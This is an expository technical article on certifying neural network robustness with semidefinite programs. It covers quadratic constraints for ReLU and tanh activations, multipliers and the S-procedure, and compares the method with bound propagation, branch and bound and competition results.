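# Semidefinite Programs with Multipliers for Verifying Neural Network Robustness

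## Worst-case output bounds and the mathematics they need

Semidefinite programs with multipliers can prove limits on the output of a neural network. A neural network is a function composed of many simple numerical steps, with weights fitted to data by training. A very small change in its input can change its output a great deal. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Testing altered copies one at a time can uncover such failures but cannot rule them out, since there are infinitely many copies. To prove a limit that holds for all of them, a verifier describes each nonlinear step of the network with quadratic inequalities and gives each inequality a numerical weight, called its multiplier. It then solves a convex optimisation problem, the semidefinite program, to find the multipliers that prove the smallest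 limit.

A proof needs a precise claim. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that it is extremely hard to define formally when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a network. Robustness is much easier to define. It means that small changes to a given picture should not change the network's answer.

### The verification problem

A feedforward network passes an input vector x through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. A neuron's activation function takes its pre-activation y and returns its post-activation z. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, z = max(0, y). A ReLU neuron is active when y is positive, so that z = y, and inactive when y is negative, so that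 z = 0. The last layer usually has no activation function. In a classifier, its output f(x) holds one score per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score.

Verification adds a perturbation set X, the inputs over which a property must hold, and a vector c that picks out one linear quantity of the output. The task is to find

f* = max c·f(x) over all x in X,

or, failing that, a certified bound: a number d that provably is at least f*. The difference d − f* is the gap. Many papers use the mirror image. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, for instance, minimise the output and try to prove that the minimum is not negative. Changing the sign of c turns one version into the other.

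Sometimes c selects a single output. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. One property requires that the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" not exceed 1500 whenever an intruding aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower than one's own. Any certified bound d ≤ 1500 on that score over all such inputs proves the property.

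For a classifier, the usual quantity is a margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, so c has +1 in the wrong class's position and −1 in the right one's. The perturbation set is typically a box in which each pixel may move by at most ε. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, define a network as certifiably robust at an input if the maximum margin is negative for every wrong class, which means the right class scores highest everywhere in the box. With ten classes, this takes nine maximisations. A negative d for each is enough, since f* ≤ d. A positive d is inconclusive, because either a successful attack exists or the gap between d and f* is too large.

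A small network from the same paper will serve as a running example. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The output is z₁ + z₂. Depending on which neurons are active, it equals 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁, and none of these can exceed 2. The input (1, 1) attains 2, so f* = 2.

### Attacks give lower bounds

An attack searches the perturbation set for an input with a high value of c·f(x). Any value it finds is attained at a permitted input, so it is at most f*. In the example, trying (0.5, 0.5) shows that f* ≥ 1 but not how much larger f* could be. An attack that reaches a positive margin disproves robustness, but a failed attack does not prove it. Defences supported only by failed attacks have a poor record. Raghunathan and colleagues mention one that was broken within five days of its proposal and seven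 from a single 2018 conference that were broken together.

More thorough search does not change this. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant in the field's annual competition, combines spread-out sampling with optimisation and declares a property true if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound", in a description reproduced by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

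### Why exact computation is hard

Fixing which ReLUs are active makes the network an affine function and turns the conditions for that pattern into linear inequalities. Linear programming can then find the maximum for that pattern quickly. But there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns for n neurons, or about 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300. The perturbation set usually rules out many of them because some neurons keep the same sign throughout it. The difficulty comes from the unstable neurons, which can take either sign.

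Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their hardness argument encoded logical formulas as networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proofs of both NP membership and hardness. The original membership proof relied on guessing a violating input, without showing that the input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. The hardness proof treated real numbers as truth values in a way that was invalid. The repaired theorem is about whether a violation exists. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete and just as hard.

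One might hope that small or simply shaped networks escape. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that a single hidden layer and a single output already suffice for hardness. Their reduction is short. Take a graph whose edges carry integer weights w, some of them negative, and ask whether one can divide the vertices into two groups so that the edges running between the groups have positive total weight. This is NP-complete. Now give the network one input per vertex and two ReLUs per edge, with output

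Σ w_ij · (max(0, x_i − x_j) + max(0, x_j − x_i)) = Σ w_ij · |x_i − x_j|.

Setting x_i = 1 in one group and 0 in the other makes the output equal to the weight between the groups. Conversely, if any input gives a positive output, some division has positive weight, because every input is a non-negative combination of such 0/1 vectors and their negatives, and its output is the same combination of their outputs. Scaling the input scales the output, so the whole construction fits inside an arbitrarily small ball. Choosing a smaller or more convenient perturbation set therefore does not make the problem easier, as long as the set contains some open region. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), the problem also remains NP-complete for deep ReLU networks only four neurons wide.

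These statements apply to the worst instances, and trained networks are often easier to verify. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track.

### Relaxation, soundness and completeness

A relaxation replaces a hard maximisation with an easier one over a larger set. Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum, so the easier problem gives an upper bound. For example, the maximum of a(1 − a) is 0 when a must be 0 or 1. If a may be any number between 0 and 1, the maximum is 1/4, reached at a = 1/2. The relaxed maximum is a valid upper bound, but it is 1/4 above the true maximum.

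A verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample for every instance. A single relaxation is sound but incomplete, since it can fail to prove a true property. The competition penalises false answers much more heavily than missing ones. A correct result earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and an error loses 150. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also make an implementation unsound even when the underlying mathematics is sound. Until 2026 the organisers checked counterexamples with a small numerical tolerance, so two tools could give contradictory answers that both counted as correct, as Ladner and colleagues explain.

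### Semidefinite matrices and programs

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if v·Mv ≥ 0 for every vector v. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is positive semidefinite because v·Mv = (v₁ − v₂)². The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is not, even though all its entries are positive, because v = (1, −1) gives v·Mv = −2.

The expression v·Mv is a quadratic form. With v = (1, x, z), the constant 1 followed by the inputs and post-activations, quadratic forms cover every polynomial of degree two or less in x and z. The constant term goes in the top left corner of M, each linear coefficient is split equally between the first row and first column, and the quadratic terms fill the rest. For one input and one neuron, d − z has the matrix with rows (d, 0, −1/2), (0, 0, 0) and (−1/2, 0, 0). Proving that z never exceeds d means proving that this form is non-negative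 for every x and z that can occur in the network. No choice of d makes the matrix positive semidefinite, since d − z is negative for large z, so the proof has to use what is known about x and z.

An even smaller case shows how. Suppose one knows that x² ≤ 1 and wants an upper bound d on x. For any number λ,

d − x = λ(1 − x²) + (d − λ − x + λx²).

If λ ≥ 0, the first term on the right is non-negative for every permitted x. The second term is a quadratic form in (1, x) whose matrix has rows (d − λ, −1/2) and (−1/2, λ). If that matrix is also positive semidefinite, the whole right-hand side is non-negative, so x ≤ d. The matrix entries depend linearly on the unknowns d and λ, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimising d subject to this LMI and λ ≥ 0 is a semidefinite program (SDP), which optimises a linear function under LMIs.

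One can solve this example by hand, because a symmetric two-by-two matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its diagonal entries and determinant are non-negative. This condition gives d ≥ λ + 1/(4λ). The multiplier λ = 1 proves x ≤ 1.25, and λ = 1/2 proves x ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. A poorly chosen multiplier makes the bound looser but never invalid.

### The methods of comparison

Interval arithmetic requires less computation than any other way to bound a network. It carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from layer to layer. In the running example, both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, both post-activations lie between 0 and 2, and the bound on their sum is 4. No input reaches this bound, because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1, but interval arithmetic does not account for this conflict.

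Linear bound propagation, the technique behind the verifier CROWN, bounds each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of plain numbers. If an unstable ReLU's pre-activation y lies between l and u, its post-activation z lies on or below the straight line joining the two ends of its graph, so z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l). In the example, this gives z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding the two gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, so the bound is 3. The maximum of a linear function a·x + b over a box with centre x̂ and half-width ε is a·x̂ + ε Σ|a_i| + b, so the last step needs no solver. Deeper networks require one upper and one lower line per neuron and repeated substitution back to the input. These computations run well on graphics processors.

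The triangle relaxation keeps the upper line and both lower limits, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, which together enclose the graph of the ReLU in the smallest possible triangle. A linear program then maximises over all neurons at once, which in a deep network can give a better bound than using a single lower line for each neuron. In the example the bound is still 3, because at the input (1, 0) the triangles allow post-activations of 1.5 and 1.5, while the true values are 1 and 1.

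Mixed-integer programming closes the gap by adding a variable a for each unstable neuron that must equal 0 or 1. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) uses the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ ua and z ≤ y − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces z = y, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. Letting a take any value from 0 to 1 gives the triangle again, which is the tightest convex relaxation based on y alone. When y is a combination of several bounded inputs, there are exponentially many tighter linear inequalities. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives a linear-time routine for selecting the useful ones, which cut a leading solver's running time by a factor of seven on smaller instances.

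Branch and bound divides a problem that a relaxation cannot settle into parts and bounds each part separately. It can divide the input box, or it can split on a neuron, treating it as active in one branch and inactive in the other. In the running example, the goal might be to prove that the output stays below 2.5. With the first neuron inactive, the triangle bound drops to 2, which settles that branch. With it active, the bound is still 3, but splitting that branch on the other neuron lowers the bound to 2 in both parts. The procedure is complete for ReLU networks if splitting continues far enough, but the computation required can grow exponentially. Reluplex is a related method that delays splitting a ReLU for as long as it can.

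Linear bound propagation on graphics processors combined with branch and bound is the state of the art in 2026. The competition results give an idea of how much branching adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that uses linear bound propagation without splitting, proved 544 properties in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions semidefinite programming. Scores depend on the number of instances settled before a timeout, so a tighter bound helps only if it can be computed in time.

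### From control theory to neural networks

Control engineers used multipliers and quadratic inequalities long before these were applied to neural networks. They need to prove that a system remains stable even when a component is nonlinear, varies over time or is only partly known. To do this, they replace the component with inequalities that its input and output always satisfy, and then prove stability from the inequalities alone. The central step is the S-procedure, which derives one quadratic inequality from others by taking a weighted sum, as in the example with λ above. Vladimir Yakubovich developed its theory. In 1997 Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer unified many such descriptions of components in a framework called integral quadratic constraints.

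An activation function is a nonlinear component in this sense. The first semidefinite bounds were for networks with one hidden layer. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues published a relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth. On the running example it gives a bound of 1 + √2, about 2.41, compared with 3 from the triangle relaxation and a true maximum of 2. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) approached the problem from robust control in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. Their method, now called DeepSDP, also covers activation functions other than the ReLU. They made one change to the control engineers' definition of a quadratic constraint, adding the constant 1 to the vector of signals so that the same matrices could also express linear constraints, such as an upper limit on a neuron's value.

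## Describing activation functions by quadratic constraints

A quadratic constraint (QC) on an activation function φ is an inequality of degree two that holds at every point of the function's graph. In matrix form, it is a symmetric matrix Q with v·Qv ≥ 0 whenever v = (1, y, z) and z = φ(y). Replacing the function with such inequalities is a relaxation, because pairs (y, z) off the graph may satisfy them too, and these pairs make the bound looser. Each extra inequality can exclude some of these pairs, but it also adds a multiplier to the semidefinite program.

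### Sectors, values and slopes

The function tanh is a convenient first example. Its graph is S-shaped, passes through the origin with slope 1, and flattens towards −1 on the left and 1 on the right. At y = 3 its value is about 0.995.

A sector bound places the graph between two straight lines through the origin, z = αy and z = βy:

(z − αy)(z − βy) ≤ 0.

A product is negative only if its factors have opposite signs, so z must lie between αy and βy. For tanh the lines have slopes 0 and 1, and the constraint becomes z(z − y) ≤ 0. At y = 3 this allows every z from 0 to 3. The sector captures the sign of z and the fact that |z| never exceeds |y|, but not the way tanh flattens for large |y|.

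A value bound supplies part of what is missing. If z always lies between a and b, then

(z − a)(b − z) ≥ 0,

which for tanh is 1 − z² ≥ 0. The two constraints together narrow z at y = 3 to the range from 0 to 1. The product is at least as useful as the separate linear inequalities z ≥ a and z ≤ b, because

(b − a)(z − a) = (z − a)(b − z) + (z − a)².

Any proof that relies on z ≥ a can instead use the product and add a square, which is never negative. A box-shaped perturbation set can be described by the same kind of product, with one for each input coordinate.

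A slope bound restricts the straight line joining any two points of the graph. If its slope always lies between α and β, then for all y and y′

(φ(y) − φ(y′) − α(y − y′)) (φ(y) − φ(y′) − β(y − y′)) ≤ 0.

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−y)) all have slopes between 0 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues attribute this to common activation functions being derivatives of convex functions, since such derivatives cannot decrease.

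Fixing y′ turns the slope bound into a sector whose lines cross at (y′, φ(y′)) instead of at the origin. For tanh with y′ = 1, the lines cross at (1, 0.762), and at y = 3 the sector runs from 0.762 to 2.762. Adding the value bound narrows that range to between 0.762 and 1. Shifted sectors also cover the sigmoid, whose graph passes through (0, 1/2) rather than the origin. Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid with slopes between 0 and 1, but its slope never exceeds 1/4, and using that limit makes the sector a quarter as wide.

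Several sectors can follow a curve more closely than one. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a single sector for the sigmoid as very conservative. Two carefully placed sectors give a much tighter description because together they capture the curve's inflection point. However, they also double the number of inequalities, so the optimisation requires more computation.

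All of these constraints are global: they hold for every y. Interval arithmetic gives a range for each pre-activation, and a local constraint only has to hold within that range. The ratio tanh(y)/y approaches 1 near zero and falls as |y| grows, so the sector can have slopes 0.482 and 1 if y lies between −1 and 2, or 0.482 and 0.762 if y lies between 1 and 2. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* (2026) computes local tanh sectors for a neural controller by propagating intervals from the first hidden layer to the last. These sectors are valid as long as the controlled system's state stays inside a set fixed in advance.

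Wide ranges remove most of the benefit. For example, the lower slope is only 0.05 for y between −20 and 20. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022) recommends two overlapping sectors for tanh when the range is wide.

### The exact description of a ReLU

The ReLU also lies in the sector with slopes 0 and 1, but the sector alone describes it poorly. At y = −1 it allows any z between −1 and 0, although the true value is 0. The graph of the ReLU runs along the edges of the sector and never through its interior, so the inequality can become an equality. Two linear inequalities then select the correct edge on each side of zero:

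z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0.

The equality z(z − y) = 0 allows only z = 0 or z = y. For y = −1, these values are 0 and −1, and z ≥ 0 rules out −1. For y = 2, they are 0 and 2, and z ≥ y rules out 0. Together, the three constraints hold exactly when z = max(0, y). Raghunathan and colleagues built their 2018 relaxation on this description.

The multiplier for an equality may be positive or negative, because an equality implies inequalities in both directions. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, write the third condition as the inequality z(y − z) ≥ 0. Together with the other two conditions, it describes the same points, but its multiplier must be non-negative.

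Even when the constraints describe each neuron exactly, the bound for the network can be too large. In the running example, the bound was 1 + √2, while the true maximum was 2. One way to lower such bounds is to add constraints that link different neurons.

### Pairs of neurons with the same activation function

If neurons i and j have the same activation function, (y_i, z_i) and (y_j, z_j) are two points on one graph, and the slope bound applies to them. For slopes between 0 and 1 it becomes the repeated-activation constraint

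(z_i − z_j) ((y_i − y_j) − (z_i − z_j)) ≥ 0.

The neuron with the larger pre-activation must have at least as large a post-activation, and the difference between the post-activations cannot exceed the difference between the pre-activations. Suppose that y₁ = 1 and z₁ = 0.2, while y₂ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0.5. Each pair satisfies the sector bound. The left side of the repeated-activation constraint, however, is −0.3 × 0.8 = −0.24, so the combination is impossible. No function that never decreases could pass through both points. For tanh there is a second version. Since tanh(−y) = −tanh(y), the point (−y_j, −z_j) also lies on the graph, which gives

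(z_i + z_j) ((y_i + y_j) − (z_i + z_j)) ≥ 0.

The two neurons may be in different layers. A network with 300 neurons has 44,850 pairs, so the number of multipliers quickly becomes a problem. Fazlyab and colleagues tested which pairs matter on ReLU networks with random weights. Dropping the pairs within a layer did not loosen the bounds in their experiments. Including pairs across layers clearly tightened the bounds, especially in deep networks. Most pairs were redundant, but Fazlyab and colleagues did not settle how to identify the useful ones in advance.

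For the ReLU, the pair constraint splits into simpler parts. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from the fact that both z and s = z − y are non-negative. Products of non-negative numbers are non-negative, so any two neurons satisfy z_i z_j ≥ 0, s_i s_j ≥ 0 and z_i s_j ≥ 0. The left side of the repeated-activation constraint equals (z_i − z_j)(s_j − s_i). Since z_i s_i = 0 and z_j s_j = 0, expanding it leaves

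z_i s_j + z_j s_i.

The repeated-activation constraint is thus the sum of two product constraints with equal weights. If each product has its own multiplier, the program can prove everything it could with the repeated-activation constraint, and possibly more. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, proved that non-negative combinations of such products, together with the equalities z_i s_i = 0, include all of DeepSDP's global ReLU constraints.

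Multiplying the ReLU's input y by a non-negative number multiplies its output z by the same number. In their study of recurrent networks, Vahedi Noori and colleagues found that this property adds nothing to the product constraints, because rescaling a non-negative multiplier gives another non-negative multiplier. It does enlarge the set of constraints for a verifier that uses only slope bounds.

### Stable neurons and the local ReLU matrix

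A neuron is stable if its pre-activation range lies on one side of zero, so it is always active or always inactive. In the running example, suppose the box shrinks so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Both pre-activations then lie between 0 and 1.5, and the output is 2x₁.

For an active neuron, the inequality z ≥ y becomes z = y. For an inactive one, z ≥ 0 becomes z = 0. The repeated-activation constraint for two neurons also becomes an equality if both are active, because y_i − y_j equals z_i − z_j and the second factor is zero, or if both are inactive, because the first factor is zero. The multipliers for these equalities may take either sign, and this wider choice can lower the certified bound but never raise it.

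The complete matrix follows from adding up the constraints. Give each neuron two slopes α_i and β_i, equal to 0 and 1 if the neuron is unstable, 1 and 1 if it is active, and 0 and 0 if it is inactive. Every neuron then satisfies

(z_i − α_i y_i)(z_i − β_i y_i) = 0.

Weight this equality with −λ_i, the inequality z_i − y_i ≥ 0 with ν_i, the inequality z_i ≥ 0 with η_i, and each repeated-activation constraint with λ_ij. The weighted sum is non-negative:

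Σ_i [ −λ_i (z_i − α_i y_i)(z_i − β_i y_i) + ν_i (z_i − y_i) + η_i z_i ] + Σ_{i<j} λ_ij (z_i − z_j)((y_i − y_j) − (z_i − z_j)) ≥ 0.

Now let y and z stand for the vectors of all pre- and post-activations. Doubling the sum, to avoid fractions, and sorting its terms gives the blocks of the matrix Q for v = (1, y, z):

| Block of Q | Content |
|---|---|
| constant with constant | 0 |
| constant with y | −ν |
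| constant with z | ν + η |
| y with y | −2 diag(αβλ) |
| y with z | diag((α + β)λ) + T |
| z with z | −2 diag(λ) − 2T |

Here diag(αβλ) is the diagonal matrix with entries α_i β_i λ_i, and the other diagonal matrices follow the same pattern. The matrix T has the negated pair multiplier −λ_ij in positions (i, j) and (j, i), and its i-th diagonal entry is the sum of all pair multipliers that involve neuron i. The multipliers λ_i may have either sign, as may ν_i for active neurons, η_i for inactive neurons, and λ_ij for two neurons that are both active or both inactive. All other multipliers must be non-negative.

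The term −2 diag(λ) in the last block comes from the squares z_i². The local matrix printed by Fazlyab and colleagues omits this term, apparently because of a misprint, since their global matrix includes it. For one unstable neuron with λ = −1 and all other multipliers zero, the printed matrix gives the inequality −2yz ≥ 0, which is false at y = z = 1. A verifier that used this matrix could therefore certify false bounds.

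Removing stable neurons before building the program makes it smaller. Khalife and colleagues delete inactive neurons from the weight matrices and replace active ones with the identity. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) uses only global constraints, on the grounds that local ones require more assumptions about the inputs and the activation function.

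### All quadratic constraints for the ReLU

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes every quadratic constraint that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies. Researchers had found earlier constraints by trial and insight, and might have missed useful ones.

The quadratic constraints that describe ReLUs use copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix C is copositive if a·Ca ≥ 0 for every vector a with non-negative entries. Positive semidefiniteness is a stronger condition because it requires the inequality for all vectors. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), an earlier example of a matrix that is not positive semidefinite, is copositive because all its entries are positive. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022) brought these matrices into the analysis of ReLU networks.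 Unlike positive semidefinite matrices, they make use of the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative.

The proof of the completeness theorem takes one activation pattern at a time. Let D be a diagonal matrix with +1 for each active neuron and −1 for each inactive one, and let a be the vector of absolute values |y_i|. Then y = Da. The post-activations are z = ½(I + D)a, since ½(1 + 1) = 1 keeps the value of an active neuron and ½(1 − 1) = 0 removes that of an inactive one. Inserting both into a quadratic form (y, z)·M(y, z) turns it into a·M_D a, where

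M_D = BᵀMB, and B is the matrix D stacked on top of ½(I + D).

Within one pattern, a can be any non-negative vector, so the form is non-negative exactly when M_D is copositive. M is therefore a valid constraint exactly when M_D is copositive for all 2ⁿ patterns. If M_D is not copositive for some pattern, any non-negative vector a with a·M_D a < 0 gives an input that violates the constraint.

For a single neuron, the theorem is easy to check by hand for the form py² + 2qyz + rz². An inactive neuron has z = 0, which requires p ≥ 0. An active neuron has z = y, which requires p + 2q + r ≥ 0. For z(y − z), both p and p + 2q + r are zero, so the negative of this form is also valid, which again shows that z(y − z) = 0.

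With two or more neurons, the complete set admits only two functions, the ReLU and its flipped version, min(0, y). The flipped version remains because a quadratic form keeps its value when y and z both change sign. These results are for forms without a constant term. If the vector also includes the constant 1, z ≥ 0 can be stated directly, which excludes the flipped function. The same substitution then gives 2ⁿ copositivity conditions on matrices with one more row and column.

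Verifiers do not use the complete set for networks of ordinary size because the number of conditions doubles with each neuron, reaching 1,024 for ten neurons, and testing even one matrix for copositivity is coNP-complete. A standard substitute is to require C = S + N, where S is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries. Every such C is copositive, and every copositive matrix up to four by four can be written this way. This turns each condition into a linear matrix inequality but does not reduce the number of conditions.

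A much smaller subset needs only one copositive matrix, which acts on the vector of all s_i and z_i. The equalities z_i s_i = 0 keep their free multipliers. Vahedi Noori and colleagues proved that slope-based constraints add nothing to this subset. They also showed that it is weaker than the complete set, using a feedback system with four ReLUs. They strengthened the connection to the ReLUs until the program could no longer prove the system stable, which happened at a strength of 0.699 with the subset and about 1.10 with the complete set. With four neurons, and therefore only 16 patterns, computing twenty performance bounds took 17.5 seconds with the subset and 22.1 seconds with the complete set.

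For larger ReLU networks, Khalife and colleagues divide the unstable neurons into blocks, each with at most ten neurons, for example, and apply the subset to each block. This also tightened their bounds for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks described earlier.

### Fitting constraints to tanh

No finite list of quadratic inequalities can describe tanh exactly, because no part of its curve satisfies a quadratic equation. For such functions, Khalife and colleagues find candidate constraints numerically and then prove that they hold.

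The first step divides the range of y into overlapping pieces. For each piece, a convex optimisation problem chooses the six coefficients of a quadratic

q(y, z) = c₁y² + c₂z² + c₃yz + c₄y + c₅z + c₆.

The quadratic q should be positive, with some margin, at sample points on the curve and negative at selected points off the curve. Violations and large coefficients incur a penalty. The choice of off-curve points shapes the constraint. For instance, if they lie just above the curve, the quadratic acts as an upper bound there. Sampling the whole range discourages a quadratic that fits one piece well but cuts through the curve elsewhere.

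Samples cannot prove that q is non-negative between them. The second step therefore looks for a sum-of-squares certificate. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can never be negative. Suppose that the polynomials g₁, g₂, … are non-negative on some region. If there are sums of squares σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … with

q = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …,

then q is non-negative on the whole region. The identity that proved x ≤ 1 in the previous section had the same form, with a constant weight λ. Finding the σ's is itself a semidefinite program, and a small one, since only y and z occur in it.

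Sum-of-squares certificates work with polynomials, and tanh is not a polynomial, so Khalife and colleagues approximate it on ten intervals covering the range from −20 to 20. They use a constant on each of the two outer intervals and a polynomial of degree seven on each of the eight inner ones. Each approximation p has a proven maximum error ε. The certificate shows that q ≥ 0 wherever |z − p(y)| ≤ ε, a thin band that contains the tanh curve.

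They fitted four quadratics to the left half of the curve and obtained four more by symmetry. The value bound 1 − z² ≥ 0 brings the total to nine constraints. These need to be derived only once, because every tanh neuron whose pre-activation stays between −20 and 20 can use them with its own multipliers.

### How much the fitted constraints help

Khalife and colleagues tested the nine constraints on tanh networks with random weights. The networks had 10, 20 or 40 inputs and 2, 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and the researchers generated 100 networks for each of the 27 architectures. Every input could vary between −1 and 1. Each method computed an upper and a lower bound on each of the two outputs, and the researchers compared the widths of the resulting intervals.

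The same semidefinite program gave intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider when it used only two generic constraints, the sector z(y − z) ≥ 0 and the value bound 1 − z² ≥ 0. This baseline omitted local sectors, shifted sectors and repeated-activation constraints, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement those would have achieved.

α-CROWN is a form of linear bound propagation that optimises the slopes of its bounding lines. With 16 neurons per layer, its intervals were on average 7.9% narrower than those from the fitted constraints, and 24.5% narrower in the most favourable architecture. With 64 neurons per layer, the fitted constraints gave narrower intervals in every architecture, and those of α-CROWN were up to 26.6% wider. The table shows a selection of the results. Its width columns give the difference from the program with fitted constraints, so a negative number means a narrower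 interval.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Width, generic | Width, α-CROWN | Time, fitted | Time, generic | Time, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | +72.4% | −1.5% | 0.59 s | 0.36 s | 3.35 s |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | +94.7% | −24.5% | 3.66 s | 0.65 s | 23.16 s |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | +87.7% | +10.1% | 300.8 s | 14.6 s | 22.6 s |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | +38.7% | +2.6% | 1.65 s | 0.43 s | 3.80 s |
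| 40 | 2 | 64 | +73.0% | +18.7% | 17.67 s | 2.55 s | 3.29 s |
| 40 | 6 | 64 | +84.4% | +24.8% | 378.0 s | 17.6 s | 21.7 s |

The running time of the fitted program depends mainly on the total number of neurons. The program was faster than α-CROWN on the smallest networks but took about 17 times as long on the largest. The generic program, which has two multipliers per neuron instead of nine, took between 40% and 95% less time than the fitted one. Hardware affects the comparison with α-CROWN, which ran on a graphics processor while the semidefinite programs ran on a desktop computer. The α-CROWN bounds also came from a single pass without branching, so on the largest networks a user could use the several minutes saved to run branch and bound.

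Two other tools gave wider intervals on all 27 architectures. NNV, which represents sets of possible values by a generalised kind of polytope, gave intervals 35.5% to 103.8% wider. CORA, which uses symmetric polytopes called zonotopes, gave intervals 10.0% to 36.4% wider but took at most 0.13 seconds per network.

The advantage was much smaller on a trained network. For a controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons, the fitted constraints gave bounds about 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN and 6.4% tighter than NNV. Computing the bounds in all the chosen output directions took 28.5 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for α-CROWN. Results for random weights may overstate the practical gain, but one controller is not enough to show how large the difference usually is.

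### Activation functions without slope bounds

Some activation functions act on several pre-activations at once. GroupSort sorts the values within each group, and MaxMin is the special case of groups of two. MaxMin turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 2) into (2, 0), so raising the second input raises the first output. A slope bound between 0 and 1 cannot describe this dependence. It also cannot describe the Householder function, which either leaves a group unchanged or reflects it.

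One can rewrite MaxMin with ReLUs and apply their slope bounds, but Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, found the result too loose. The resulting bound allows MaxMin to increase the distance between two inputs by a factor of up to √2, although MaxMin never increases it. They derived new constraints for GroupSort from the facts that sorting never increases this distance and leaves a group's sum unchanged. These constraints compare the network's behaviour at two inputs, as methods for Lipschitz bounds require. For a single Householder group, Vahedi Noori and colleagues found a complete set of ordinary quadratic constraints that needs only two positive semidefiniteness conditions and no copositive matrices.

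## Combining the constraints with multipliers into a semidefinite program

Each constraint on an activation function describes one neuron or one pair of neurons. A bound on the network's output must combine all of these constraints with the limits on the input. DeepSDP gives each constraint a multiplier, adds the weighted terms, and checks the sum with a single linear matrix inequality. The S-procedure justifies this step.

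### The S-procedure

Let q₀, q₁, …, q_k be quadratic functions. The aim is to prove that q₀ is non-negative wherever q₁, …, q_k all are. It is enough to find numbers τ₁, …, τ_k ≥ 0 such that

q₀(v) − τ₁q₁(v) − … − τ_k q_k(v) ≥ 0 for every vector v.

At any point where q₁, …, q_k are non-negative, q₀ is then at least as large as a sum of non-negative terms. Requiring the inequality at every v makes the search practical, because a quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite, so the condition on the multipliers is an LMI. Control engineers often write this condition with the signs reversed. In *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019), for example, F₀ + Σ τ_i F_i ≤ 0 implies F₀ ≤ 0 wherever every F_i ≥ 0. DeepSDP uses this form.

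According to *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007), the control theorists Lur'e and Postnikov were probably the first to use the idea in practice, in the 1940s, though they had no well-founded theory for it. In 1971 Yakubovich proved that when there is only one constraint and some point satisfies it strictly, a multiplier exists whenever the implication is true. If no point satisfies the constraint strictly, there may be no such multiplier. For example, −x² ≥ 0 forces x = 0, so it implies x ≥ 0, but x + τx² is negative for small negative x whatever the value of τ.

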